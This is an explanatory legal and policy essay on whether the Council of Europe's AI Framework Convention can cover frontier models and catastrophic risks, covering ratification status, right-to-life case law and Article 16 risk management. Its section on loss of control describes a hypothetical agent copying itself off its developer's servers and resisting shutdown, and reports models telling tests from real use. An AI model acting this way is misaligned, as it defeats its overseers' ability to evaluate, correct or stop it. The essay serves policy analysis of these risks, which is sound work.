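# Can a human-rights treaty on AI address frontier models and catastrophic risks?

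## The treaty, the models and the risks in question

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the Convention), which opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, is the first legally binding international treaty on AI. States that ratify it promise to keep the development and use of AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its drafters had in mind problems such as biased algorithms and state surveillance. Governments now also worry about the most capable AI models and about much larger harms, such as a system that nobody can stop, an epidemic that began with a model's advice, or the breakdown of a society's institutions. Whether the Convention can address such harms depends on what its terms mean and which states accept them.

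### The Council of Europe and its treaty

The Council of Europe, founded in 1949, is an organisation of 46 states that works to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is separate from the European Union, although all 27 EU states belong to it, along with others such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Ukraine. Unlike the EU, it cannot pass laws that apply directly in its member states. It works largely through treaties, which each state can choose whether to ratify. The best known is the European Convention on Human Rights, which all 46 members have joined. Its court in Strasbourg hears complaints from individuals against states.

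Work on an AI treaty began in 2019, when an ad hoc committee studied whether one was feasible. A successor committee wrote and negotiated the text from 2022. According to the Council of Europe, its 46 members drafted the treaty with the EU and eleven outside participants, including the United States, Japan, Canada and Israel but not China. Another 68 representatives of civil society, academia and industry took part. The Committee of Ministers, where each member government has a seat, adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024.

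The treaty's official commentary, the Explanatory Report (Council of Europe, 2024), lists the documents that the negotiators drew on, some of which deal with the most advanced models. They include the code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that the G7 governments adopted in October 2023, and the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which governments at the first AI Safety Summit wrote of possible catastrophic harm from such models. The drafters therefore knew of this concern, but their examples of serious risks were discrimination, gender inequality, the undermining of democratic processes, damage to dignity or autonomy, and repression by states. They added that AI would bring challenges nobody could yet foresee. The commentary helps in understanding the treaty, but according to its opening paragraphs it is not an authoritative interpretation, so a government or a court may read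 the treaty differently.

In treaty law, a "framework" convention sets general duties and leaves the detail to national law and later instruments. The United Nations climate convention of 1992, for example, contained no binding emission targets for particular countries, and states added those in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. A protocol is a further treaty attached to an existing one, and it binds only the states that ratify it. The preamble to the Council of Europe's (2024) AI treaty likewise provides that "further instruments" may supplement the Convention on specific issues.

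### What a Party must do

A Party is a state, or the European Union, that has ratified the Convention and for which it is in force. Under Article 1, each Party must "adopt or maintain" measures that give effect to the Convention, and must scale them to the severity and probability of the harm. According to the Explanatory Report, a Party may meet its obligations with existing laws, and its measures may include non-binding guidance. The drafters wanted Parties to apply existing human rights to AI and did not intend to create new ones.

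The duties apply to "activities within the lifecycle" of AI systems, from design to retirement. The central duty, in Article 4, requires Parties to have measures to ensure that these activities are consistent with their human-rights obligations. Under Article 5, Parties must seek to ensure that nobody uses AI systems to undermine democratic institutions, judicial independence or access to justice, and must seek to protect public debate and people's ability to form opinions freely.

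Seven principles follow in Articles 7 to 13: dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation. They are not equally demanding. On accountability, a Party must take measures "to ensure" it. On reliability, a Party takes measures "as appropriate" to "promote" it, and these could include requirements on quality and security. On safe innovation, the text only calls on Parties to make supervised test environments possible, again as appropriate. The two principles closest to what an engineer would call safety thus have the softest verbs in the chapter. That is a poor start for anyone who hopes to find a safety obligation in the treaty, meaning a duty aimed at the dangerous capabilities or behaviour of a model itself, such as testing before release, limits on capability or incident reports. (Article 16, on managing risk, has firmer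 wording.)

Articles 14 and 15 deal with people whom AI has harmed. Suppose that a bank's AI system turns down loan applicants because of their ethnic origin. The Party must have measures to ensure that the relevant facts about the system are documented, that the applicants get enough information to contest the refusal, and that they can complain to a competent authority. People must also have effective procedural safeguards where a system significantly affects their enjoyment of human rights. These protections work well when there is an identifiable applicant and refusal. It's harder to see how they would work after an engineered epidemic, when the victims may never learn that a model played a part.

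Oversight is mostly national. Under Article 26, each Party must set up or designate at least one independent body with the powers, expertise and resources to oversee compliance. Internationally, the Conference of the Parties, made up of representatives of all Parties, can recommend how to interpret and apply the Convention and consider additions to it. Each Party must report to the Conference within two years of becoming a Party, and periodically after that. Article 25 also requires Parties to exchange relevant information, as appropriate, about AI's significant effects on rights and democracy, including risks that have arisen in research. The Convention creates no court or inspectorate. If two Parties disagree about what it means, they must settle the dispute through negotiation or other peaceful means.

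The Convention narrows these duties by exempting national security, national defence and much research, and by letting Parties choose how they deal with private companies.

### Signatures, ratifications and entry into force

As of early December 2026, the Convention is not in force. Under Article 30, it needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. By signing, a state expresses support and an intention to move toward ratification, but only ratification commits it to carry out the Convention's duties.

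The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories and one ratification on 23 October 2026. Albania was the latest to sign, on 15 June, and the Council of Europe (2026) also gave a total of 21 when it announced that signature. The one ratification was the EU's, on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial session in Chișinău, Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026). Bosnia and Herzegovina ratified on 28 October, according to the October page of the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). The November page, with entries up to 9 November, lists nothing further on this treaty.

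| Group | Signatories | Ratifications |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe members (15) | Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom | Bosnia and Herzegovina, 28 October 2026 |
| Other states (5) | Canada, Israel, Japan, United States, Uruguay | None |
| European Union (1) | Signed as a body | 15 May 2026 |

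The EU counts as one of the five required ratifications, but not as one of the three that must come from Council of Europe members, because it is not a member. None of its 27 states has signed separately, and some accounts give higher totals because they count those states individually. The treaty therefore needs three more ratifications, at least two of them from Council of Europe members.

The Convention enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait following the fifth ratification. If all three missing ratifications arrived before the end of December 2026, it would enter into force by 1 April 2027. The first national reports would then be due by April 2029, and developers will probably have replaced today's leading models several times by then. Until the Convention enters into force, it has no Parties in the strict sense, and the Conference of the Parties does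 not exist.

Some web pages give different information. An August 2025 update to Jeremy Werner's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (2024) gives 1 November 2025 as the date of entry into force and names the UK, France and Norway among the states that had ratified. The Dutch list contradicts both the date and the ratifications. The UK and Norway have only signed, and France has not signed in its own name.

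Switzerland shows that even a willing state can move slowly towards ratification. Its government decided in February 2025 to ratify the treaty and signed it that March. But ratification requires changes to Swiss law, and Swiss OFCOM's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page from the federal communications office, schedules the public consultation on the draft act for spring 2027. The act will contain rules on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. The first three are typical subjects of a rights treaty, while the last two could in principle extend to dangerous capabilities. No leading developer of frontier models has its headquarters in Switzerland, so the Swiss government has less reason than some others to test how broadly the text applies.

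### Frontier models and three kinds of risk

A general-purpose model is a trained AI model that can do many tasks and that companies can build into many products. The same model may answer questions in a chatbot, write software, and work as an agent, which carries out a long task step by step using tools such as a web browser. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model can lose the label within months as better ones appear.

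The Convention uses neither term. Article 2 defines an "artificial intelligence system" as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The drafters took this definition from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy economies, partly so that different countries' rules would use the same words. A chatbot that runs on a frontier model easily fits this definition, and so does a program that ranks job applicants.

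A catastrophic risk is a risk of death or damage on a very large scale, up to human extinction. Two of the three dangers that people associate with frontier models could clearly reach that scale, while the third is serious in a different way.

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. In one hypothetical case, an agent copies itself to computers outside its developer's control and continues its task after the developer has tried to shut it down. This could happen without anyone intending it, because a system that competently pursues a goal may treat a shutdown as an obstacle. Tests before release are supposed to catch such behaviour, but they have become harder to trust. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that models now more often distinguish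 a test from real use. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, testers learn little about what it will do later.

Weapons uplift is the added ability that a model gives someone to make or use biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons. Much dangerous knowledge is already in libraries and online, so uplift means the difference between what a person could do with the model and without it. That difference is hard to measure because nobody can run the full experiment. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. The safeguards show that some companies no longer felt able to dismiss the danger in their own products, but they are not evidence that a novice could succeed, since materials and laboratory skill remain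 obstacles.

Systemic harm is harm to institutions or to society as a whole that cannot be traced to one decision about one person. For example, machines could produce so much of the debate in an election campaign that voters stop believing anything, including what is true. No single message would have done the damage, and perhaps no single voter could show an injury. Such harm need not kill anyone, so it may fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk, but it could weaken the institutions a society needs to deal with the other two dangers. The term differs from "systemic risk", which the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, defines separately.

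These risks have already led some politicians to ask for a new treaty. In the autumn of 2026, the Swiss parliamentarian Linda de Ventura and 14 co-signatories filed a motion asking their government to use the June 2027 AI summit in Geneva to start work towards a binding international agreement on controlling severe AI risks. Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026) reports that the government opposed the motion but shared part of the concern. The government has decided to ratify the Convention, so the motion's supporters presumably think that the Convention leaves a gap.

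### The dispute

Those who see such a gap argue that the Convention regulates uses of AI that harm people's rights, while the gravest dangers of frontier models lie in what a model can do before anyone has used it against anybody. They can cite the Explanatory Report, where the drafters disclaim any intention to regulate "artificial intelligence technologies as such", and the Council of Europe's description of the treaty on its website as one that "does not regulate technology". Those who disagree can cite the breadth of the text. The lifecycle it covers includes the building of models, and the drafters wrote that they chose so broad a notion in order to cover future risks as well as current ones. The preamble encourages states to consider wider risks, including those to human health, and leaves open the possibility of further instruments. People on this side can therefore accept that the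 Convention contains no rule written for frontier models and still hold that its general duties apply to them, or that a protocol could add what is missing. The Explanatory Report has limited authority, so neither side can settle the question by quoting it. The remark about technology "as such" is also less decisive than it seems, because in the same paragraph the drafters direct the Convention at AI systems that have "the potential to interfere" with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. If mass death from an engineered pathogen is an interference with human rights, a system that could help to cause it may fall within those words, whatever the drafters had in mind when they listed their examples.

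## Whether a catastrophe counts as a human-rights harm

Everyone has a right to life, but an AI catastrophe that killed millions would not obviously be a human-rights harm in law. Human-rights treaties bind states, whereas the catastrophe would probably begin with a company, a criminal or a malfunctioning system. It also hasn't happened yet, and a rights treaty can address the danger in advance only if states already breach a duty when they fail to guard against it.

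### Why existing rights law decides the matter

Article 4, the Convention's central duty, refers to the obligations that each Party already has under international and domestic law rather than listing rights of its own. The Explanatory Report states in paragraph 13 that no provision of the Convention "is intended to create new human rights or human rights obligations". A lawyer who thinks Article 4 requires protection against an engineered pandemic must therefore show that human-rights law already required it. Article 4 would then apply that duty to frontier models without a separate clause on them, but it cannot create the duty, however broadly one reads "lifecycle".

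Other parts of the treaty depend on the same answer. The treaty covers only AI activities that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The duty to manage risk in Article 16 takes account of severity and probability, and concerns risks to those same three things. Paragraph 13 is only commentary, and a court could depart from it. But Article 4 also refers to obligations that exist elsewhere, so a court would need a good reason to find new ones there.

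The existing human-rights obligations differ from Party to Party. Bosnia and Herzegovina and the EU have both ratified the Convention, but the former is bound by the European Convention on Human Rights and the latter by its own Charter of Fundamental Rights. The United States, which has not ratified, is bound by the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, but not by European case law. All three instruments protect life, although the institutions that interpret them do not always agree on what this requires.

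Vladislava Stoyanova, a legal scholar at Lund University, doubts that Article 4 adds much. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), she traces how the text became less specific. A 2020 feasibility study proposed spelling out what existing rights mean for people affected by AI. Early drafts did so, for example with a right to have a human review a decision, but the negotiators dropped these rights in a July 2023 draft. She thinks the law could still develop, because the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg often consults other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets its own. The Convention's principles could therefore influence the court's case law, and Article 4 would then apply the results to AI. When she wrote, the court had not yet ruled on harm caused by an AI system.

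Even without new obligations, Parties must review their existing laws under Article 4 and make sure that these are "sufficient and effective" as AI changes, according to paragraph 41 of the Explanatory Report. A government whose rules on dangerous technology predate frontier models would have to check whether those rules still protect people.

### The argument from the right to life

The fullest case for an existing duty comes from three law professors in Hong Kong. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. Combined with Article 4, their argument runs as follows:

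1. States must protect life against foreseeable threats, including threats from private actors.
2. This duty covers threats that are uncertain but grave.
3. Advanced AI poses such a threat.
4. States must therefore regulate it.
5. Article 4 of the Convention applies this duty to the activities in an AI system's lifecycle.

The last step comes from the treaty text, and Druzin and colleagues do not rely on it. They count the Convention among the initiatives that address particular problems, such as privacy and discrimination, but miss the largest one. They object that it covers security and safe innovation but does not specifically address existential risk. That description is fair, but if they are right about the right to life, the omission matters less than they suggest, because Article 4 would bring in the corresponding duty without naming existential risk.

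They argue that people may be unable to keep control of a system more intelligent than themselves, and may be unable to give it goals that match what they want. They say that nobody can rule out disaster and that there might be no second chance, though they do not say that disaster is likely. They cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war. This is the least legal part of the argument and the weakest, because it relies on expert opinion and on thought experiments such as a machine that turns everything, including people, into paper clips. The safeguards that several developers added in 2025 against biological and chemical misuse are better evidence for a court, though they concern a different danger.

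To deal with the uncertainty, the authors turn to the precautionary principle. Under its best-known version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, states may not postpone cost-effective protection against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage merely because the science is uncertain. States have since applied similar reasoning to chemicals, biotechnology and food safety. The authors infer that the principle protects people as well as nature and can extend to a dangerous technology.

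Lawyers disagree about how much the precautionary principle demands. On a weak reading, it merely allows a state to regulate before harm is proven, which is useful if a trading partner challenges the rules. On a stronger reading, it obliges the state to act. The strongest reading reverses the burden of proof, so that a developer would have to show that a model was safe before selling it. Druzin and colleagues find this reversal logical for AI but concede that it lacks enough international support. The International Court of Justice declined to reverse the burden in a 2010 dispute over pulp mills. Druzin and colleagues' main argument requires only the middle reading. They support it with a 2011 opinion of the international tribunal for the law of the sea, which held that a state's duty of care applies where there are "plausible indications of potential risks", even if the evidence is insufficient.

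One argument for treating catastrophic AI risk as a human-rights harm combines precaution with the right to life, because each supplies something the other lacks. Precaution addresses uncertainty, but it is hard to find an international tribunal with the power to enforce it against a state over AI. Courts and monitoring bodies already oversee the right to life, but under the classic case law the danger must be real and immediate. The principle of effectiveness connects the two, since it leads courts to interpret rights so that they protect people in practice. A right that applied only once the danger was certain would be useless against an irreversible harm. Yuval Shany, the lead author of a UN commentary on the right to life, compared waiting for certainty to closing the stable door after the horse has bolted.

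Because human-rights law does not bind companies directly, the argument depends on the state's positive obligation to protect people from harm by others, in addition to its duty not to harm them itself. Courts have also applied this obligation to threats that don't come from people, such as mudslides, and the authors see no reason to exclude a system that has escaped human control. Drawing on case law about dangerous activities, they argue that the state must continuously assess the risk and regulate the activity's licensing, setup, operation, security and supervision. They leave open what such rules should look like for AI.

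Some critics reply that the benefits of AI are certain and the danger is speculative, so regulators should wait until they know more. Druzin and colleagues respond by citing Cass Sunstein, a well-known critic of the precautionary principle who still accepts a version of it for potential catastrophes that nobody can assign a probability to. That is a good answer to anyone who cites Sunstein against all precaution, but it doesn't establish a legal duty, because Sunstein was recommending a policy.

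### What the cases require

The strictest test comes from *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998). A London schoolteacher who had become fixated on a pupil shot the boy and killed his father, after months of incidents that the police knew about. The Strasbourg court held that a state breaches the right to life if its authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to an identified person and did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. The court found no breach of the right to life because the family could not show that the police had known enough at any decisive moment. If this were the only test, the argument that an AI catastrophe counts as a human-rights harm would fail, because no government could identify the person in danger or say when the harm would occur.

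The court takes a broader approach to dangerous activities. In *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004), methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and the resulting landslide buried the slum dwellings below, killing 39 people. An expert report had warned the authorities about the gas two years earlier. The court found a breach of the right to life, although no official had intended harm and nobody could have predicted which households would die. It has since relied on the case for the rule that the duty to protect life covers "any activity, whether public or not", that may put life at stake, and applies with particular force to inherently hazardous activities. This rule supports the claim that states must guard against private threats. The case gives less support to the claim that they must guard against uncertain threats, because the authorities had been warned of the danger.

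*Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v Switzerland* (2024) concerned a much larger risk. An association of older women and four of its members complained that weak climate policy exposed them to dangerous heatwaves. The court allowed the association to sue but held that the four women were not victims in the legal sense. It found that Switzerland had breached the right to respect for private and family life because the country lacked adequate rules for cutting emissions. Corina Heri explains in *Vindicating the ECtHR's Role in Environmental Matters* (2025) that, having found this breach, the court saw no need to examine the right to life. The judgment therefore shows that a state can breach human rights by regulating a global danger too weakly, but it does not settle what the right to life requires.

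The most useful case for the argument is *Cannavacciuolo and Others v Italy*, decided on 30 January 2025. For decades, criminal groups, businesses and individuals dumped, buried and burned hazardous waste on mostly private land in the Terra dei Fuochi (Land of Fires), an area near Naples with 90 municipalities and 2.9 million people. Parliamentary inquiries had reported the dumping and rising cancer rates by 1996, yet by Heri's account the authorities took no legislative measures until 2013. Italy argued that nobody had proved that the pollution caused any particular applicant's illness, but it did not deny that the waste was dangerous.

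The European Court of Human Rights rejected this defence and held unanimously that Italy had breached the right to life. It asked whether there had been a "real and imminent" risk, reading "real" as serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable, and "imminent" as close in space and time. The risk to people who had lived for years amid continuing pollution met both conditions. The lack of scientific certainty about the effects on a given applicant could not "negate the existence of a protective duty", because an important part of that duty is to investigate the risk. Otherwise a state that had failed to investigate could use its own ignorance as an excuse. The court called this "a precautionary approach".

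It also set out what Italy should have done. The authorities first had to find out where the contamination was and how bad it was. They then had to manage the risks they found, study the effects on health, combat the dumping and tell residents what they needed to know. One could draw up a similar list for frontier models, with testing in place of soil samples and incident reports in place of cancer registers.

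Outside Europe, the main authority is the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36* (2019), the commentary whose drafting Shany led. The committee consists of independent experts who monitor the 1966 Covenant, and its comments carry weight but do not bind states. The committee describes the right to life as crucial "both for individuals and for society as a whole". It says states must respond to reasonably foreseeable threats, including industrial accidents and life-threatening diseases, and may breach the right even if nobody dies. It also expressly endorses a precautionary approach to climate change and other environmental threats. Northeastern University School of Law's *UN Human Rights Committee Clarifies, Expands Guidance on Right to Life* (2018) notes that the duty to protect the environment extends to harm caused by private actors.

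Druzin and colleagues cite the committee's decision in *Daniel Billy v Australia* (2022), in which Torres Strait islanders complained about rising seas, as proof that a threat 10 to 15 years away can count. The committee did consider that threat, but it found no breach of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islands. It upheld the complaint on other rights. So a distant threat can fall within the right to life even when the state has not breached that right. Governments could likewise argue that they still have time to protect people from AI, for as long as they believe it.

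General Comment 36 also covers weapons of mass destruction, the closest precedent for a man-made threat to humanity as a whole. In 1984, the UN Human Rights Committee counted the design, testing and possession of nuclear weapons, as well as their deployment, among the greatest threats to the right to life, so a technology could count as a threat before anyone used it. The newer comment goes further and, according to the Arms Control Association's *Human Rights Body Condemns WMD*, requires states to stop the spread of such weapons and destroy their stockpiles. That duty includes keeping the weapons from non-state groups, which is also the purpose of safeguards against weapons uplift. Several nuclear-armed states objected that the subject was beyond the Covenant's scope, and they have kept their arsenals. A government with a leading AI industry could object in the same way.

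### The objections

One objection is that a catastrophe threatens everybody, while human-rights law usually requires an identifiable victim. Stoyanova points out that the feasibility study treated society-wide effects as a gap in the law for this reason. The objection is strong for harms such as the slow loss of trust in elections, where it may be impossible to identify an injured person. It is weaker for mass death, because each person killed had a right to life. In the Terra dei Fuochi case, the court found a duty despite the size of the area's population.

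The objection is stronger on the question of who may sue. In the Italian case, the European Court of Human Rights rejected the associations' complaints, by six votes to one, and those of residents outside the officially listed municipalities. FTB Chambers' *Putting Out Fires* reports that the only applicants with standing were living people with a health condition associated with the pollution. There is no such list of municipalities for a loss of control over AI, and an applicant would be in no more danger than anyone else. The Swiss association overcame a similar problem, but the court later limited that solution to climate cases. A complaint in Strasbourg about catastrophic AI risk might therefore fail before the court considered its merits. Standing is less of a problem for Article 4 because a Party owes that duty to the other Parties, who can ask about it even if no individual can sue.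 But the Convention gives them no court in which to enforce it.

The strongest objection is that the probability of catastrophe is disputed. In the Italian case, everyone agreed that dioxins and heavy metals were dangerous, and the court applied precaution only to uncertainty about what they had done to particular people. With loss of control of AI, experts disagree about whether the danger exists at all. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that precaution covers such disagreement too. The judgment does not support extending precaution that far, because a risk must still be "sufficiently ascertainable", and a scenario that rests on a chain of assumptions about future systems may not be.

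The reply is stronger if it makes a narrower claim. ECHR Blog's *A Landmark Judgment* (2025) recounts that the Italian authorities had information that raised "credible prima facie concerns" about life-threatening effects, even though the first studies had not proved a direct link. The court also noted that in 2011 the US Navy, with limited information, had issued precautions to its own personnel in the area. AI developers' safeguards against biological and chemical misuse are similar evidence, since they show that people close to the hazard took it seriously enough to act. Governments that signed the Bletchley Declaration would also find it hard to claim that they were unaware of the problem.

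That evidence supports a duty to examine what frontier models can do. A government that hosts a frontier developer and never does so is in much the same position as one that never tested the soil. It is much less clear that rights law requires the government to cap capabilities or prohibit a model. The Strasbourg court leaves states a wide choice of means in difficult technical fields and does not impose "an impossible or disproportionate burden". Stoyanova likewise stresses that a state is in breach only if the harm was foreseeable and preventable and it was reasonable to expect the state to act. A government could argue that a ban would sacrifice medical advances or let a rival take the lead, and judges would be reluctant to overrule it.

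Druzin and colleagues call precaution a general principle of international law, but they also cite authorities who disagree. A World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as one, and at least one scholar confines it to the environment. General Comment 36 endorses precaution only in that context. The argument can work without a general principle, because the European Court of Human Rights now uses precaution to interpret the right to life. But it still lacks a case outside environmental law in which the court has done so for a danger as disputed as this one. Precaution has a firmer legal basis in the EU, where it is part of the founding treaties and the courts have extended it to public health.

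A model built in one country could help to kill people in another. General Comment 36 and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights both accept that a state may be responsible for serious harm abroad that originates in its territory. Druzin and colleagues conclude that this principle "clearly" applies to AI. The position in Europe is less clear. On the day of the Swiss climate judgment, the European Court of Human Rights dismissed a complaint by six young Portuguese people against 32 other countries because the applicants were outside those countries' jurisdiction. But protecting people abroad does not require a new rule about borders. A pandemic or a system beyond human control would also endanger people in the country where it began, so if that state regulates the developer properly to protect its own residents, it protects foreigners as well.

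**People not yet born.** For many people who worry about extinction, the worst part would be the loss of all future generations. Human-rights law barely covers that loss. General Comment 36 mentions the ability of "present and future generations" to enjoy the right to life, and in the Italian case one judge wrote separately about effects across generations, but the court has not recognised claims by people who do not exist. The duty to protect life would still cover extinction in the near future, because it would kill everyone now alive, but only those deaths would count under a rights treaty. Druzin and colleagues adopt the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which also includes the permanent destruction of humanity's potential. If people survived in comfort but never regained control of their future, the right to life would hardly apply, and a claimant would have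 to rely on other rights.

The waste case shows that a human-rights court may act long after the harm begins. The Italian authorities knew of the dumping from the early 1990s, but the judgment came only in 2025, and Heri counts the decades of inaction before it among its limits. Supporters can answer that the duty exists long before the judgment and that a careful government will follow it without being sued. The court has also held that the right to life protects people who were in clear danger and survived. Both points are correct, but prevention still depends on a government that takes the law seriously or an applicant who gets to court in time. New frontier models appear within months, and a human-rights case can easily take ten years.

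### When nobody could claim a remedy

The remedies in Articles 14 and 15 help people find out what an AI system has done to them and challenge it. In most areas they also help prevent harm, because an authority that expects complaints has a reason to be careful. That incentive weakens as the harm grows, and the threat of liability disappears in the worst cases. A government may face the survivors in court after an accident that kills hundreds, but there may be no working court after a catastrophe that destroys its institutions, and there would be no one to bring a claim after extinction. Druzin and colleagues accept that the duty to prosecute those responsible may look moot if AI ended humanity, but they defend it for smaller attacks.

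For the gravest risks, a remedy has to come before the harm occurs. A resident might argue that the state has already violated the right to life by leaving a hazardous developer unregulated. The suitable remedy would be an order to regulate, since compensation would be pointless. The drafters' standard fits this claim quite well, since the Council of Europe's commentary requires a remedy to be capable of "directly remedying" the situation. General Comment 36 also supports the claim, because it allows for a breach before anyone has died.

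The details of Article 14 fit catastrophic risk less well. The article covers violations that result from activities in the lifecycle of AI systems, and a government could reply that no violation has resulted yet. Its information duties apply to systems that could "significantly affect" human rights, and the drafters left each Party to decide which systems those are. People must also know that a system affects them before they can ask about it, which is unlikely with a model that a company has not released. Public-interest organisations would be the natural claimants when everyone is equally at risk, but the commentary mentions complaints by them only "in some situations" and in line with domestic law.

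Article 15 concerns procedural safeguards, but its commentary also bears on loss of control. It says that, where appropriate, human oversight should guarantee that a system has "built-in operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself" and that it responds to its human operator. The drafters were discussing systems that make or substantially inform decisions affecting people's rights, such as one that helps to decide an asylum claim. An agent that copies itself to another company's servers makes no such decision. If loss of control does threaten the right to life, it would be strange to require an effective stop button for the asylum software but not for the agent. However, a government that wanted to limit the safeguard to decision-making systems could cite the words "where appropriate".

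## Whether the treaty governs models or only their uses

Weapons uplift and loss of control both depend on what a model can do. A model gains its abilities in training, sometimes before its developer has decided what to sell, so a treaty that applied only to particular uses of AI would come too late to address either risk. The Convention covers the whole lifecycle of an AI system, including the building of models, but several of its most practical clauses refer to how people use a system.

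Two invented examples help to test the wording. One is a hiring tool that a software company sells to employers to rank job applicants by their CVs. The other is a general-purpose model that a developer has just finished training. It can write software, translate contracts and answer questions about virology, and the developer hasn't yet decided what products to build on it.

### Systems, models and the lifecycle

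The Convention defines an AI "system" in Article 2 but does not separately define a model. Technical writing usually distinguishes the two. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) explains that the OECD treats a model as something whose parameters no longer change after training, and a system as the model plus the other components that make it work. The distinction often decides who has to comply with a rule. A duty concerning models falls on the developer that trained them, while a duty concerning systems may fall on a company that built a product with a model it did not train.

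The hiring tool is plainly an AI system. The new model is one as soon as anybody runs it, even just to test it, because the developer's engineers are then operating a machine-based system that infers from input how to generate outputs. Before that, a government could argue that no AI system exists yet, because a model stored on a disk is a very large set of numbers that takes no input and produces nothing. Article 2 does not require a stated purpose, since a system's objectives may be "explicit or implicit". The system's outputs need only be capable of influencing a physical or virtual environment.

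Paragraph 24 of the Explanatory Report supports this reading. The drafters wanted a definition flexible enough to remain valid as technology changes, and they wrote that Parties may make it more specific in national law "without limiting its scope". A Party that defined AI systems as tools for particular tasks would exclude general-purpose models and so go against that guidance.

The phrase "activities within the lifecycle" is also broad. In paragraph 15, the drafters give eight examples: planning and design, data collection, development (including "model building"), testing, supply, deployment, operation and retirement. Four of these normally come before anyone outside the company can use the system. The list is not exhaustive, and it applies no matter who carries out the activity. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (draft July 2023)* (2023) contains an earlier text that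 listed design, development, use and decommissioning instead. The change to "lifecycle" replaced that fixed list with an open category because, according to the drafters, the relevant activities may change over time. Models were already covered before the change, since the earlier list included development.

The main evidence on the other side is the drafters' disclaimer, in paragraph 12, about regulating AI technologies "as such". How much this excludes depends on what counts as regulating a technology. Training a model and testing it before sale are both things people do, so the disclaimer need not affect a rule that requires such tests. It is a bigger obstacle to a capability limit, such as a ban on any model that can plan the synthesis of a dangerous virus. A lawyer could rephrase the ban as a rule against training such a model, but it would still prohibit a property of the technology,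 regardless of who had the model or what they did with it.

### How Article 16 works

Article 16, on risk management, is the most likely basis in the Convention for a duty to examine frontier models. Its first paragraph requires each Party to have measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and mitigating the risks that AI systems pose, taking into account their actual and potential effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A Party need not carry out these tasks itself. According to the Council of Europe's commentary, it may define risk categories in its regulations or assign the assessment to the companies involved, and it may limit company assessments to certain types of system.

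All four tasks make sense for both examples. With the hiring tool, somebody has to notice that it marks down applicants from certain districts and find out how many people lose interviews as a result. They then have to remove the cause, and have a person review the rejections in the meantime. With the new model, somebody has to notice that it answers detailed questions about viruses and find out whether novices get further with it than without it. They then have to train it to refuse, and watch for users who get round the refusals. The paragraph in Article 16 refers to risks "posed by artificial intelligence systems", without limiting them to risks from a particular use. If the article ended there, it would apply to models without much difficulty.

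The second paragraph contains seven requirements for the measures:

| Article 16(2) | Hiring tool | New general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Take due account of context and intended use | Ranking applicants for an employer's vacancies | No fixed use, or only "general assistance" |
| (b) Take due account of severity and probability | Lost jobs, at a rate that past decisions can show | Anything from a wrong answer to mass death, at an unknown rate |
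| (c) Consider the views of stakeholders, where appropriate | Applicants, trade unions, equality bodies | Potentially everyone, so in practice outside experts |
| (d) Apply repeatedly throughout the lifecycle | New checks when an employer changes its criteria | Checks in training, before release and after updates |
| (e) Monitor for risks and adverse impacts | Compare selection rates between groups | Look for misuse and unexpected behaviour across many products |
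| (f) Document risks, impacts and the approach taken | Known biases and corrections | Capability tests, safeguards and reasons for release |
| (g) Require testing before first use and after significant changes, where appropriate | Trial on old applications | Tests for dangerous capabilities |

Requirements (d) to (g) fit the general-purpose model quite well. Testing before first use is close to one of the standard demands of a safety obligation, although a Party must require it only "where appropriate". (Models that a developer has not released raise a separate question under the exemption for research.)

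According to the commentary on these requirements, the views that a Party considers under (c) may include those of outside technical experts, documentation may include public reports of adverse impacts, and testing may include giving independent auditors access to "aspects" of a system. Technical experts are better placed than the general public to judge a model's capabilities in virology. Auditors' access matters more for the model than for the hiring tool. An auditor can learn a lot about a hiring tool by submitting pairs of fictitious CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. To find out what a frontier model can do, an auditor may need a version without its safeguards and enough time to work with it. Outside evaluators already test such models under voluntary agreements with developers, but Schwab and colleagues note that these evaluators complain of inconsistent access and of getting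 days rather than weeks. Under the Convention, a Party could require better access by law, or it could decide that limited access to a chatbot is enough.

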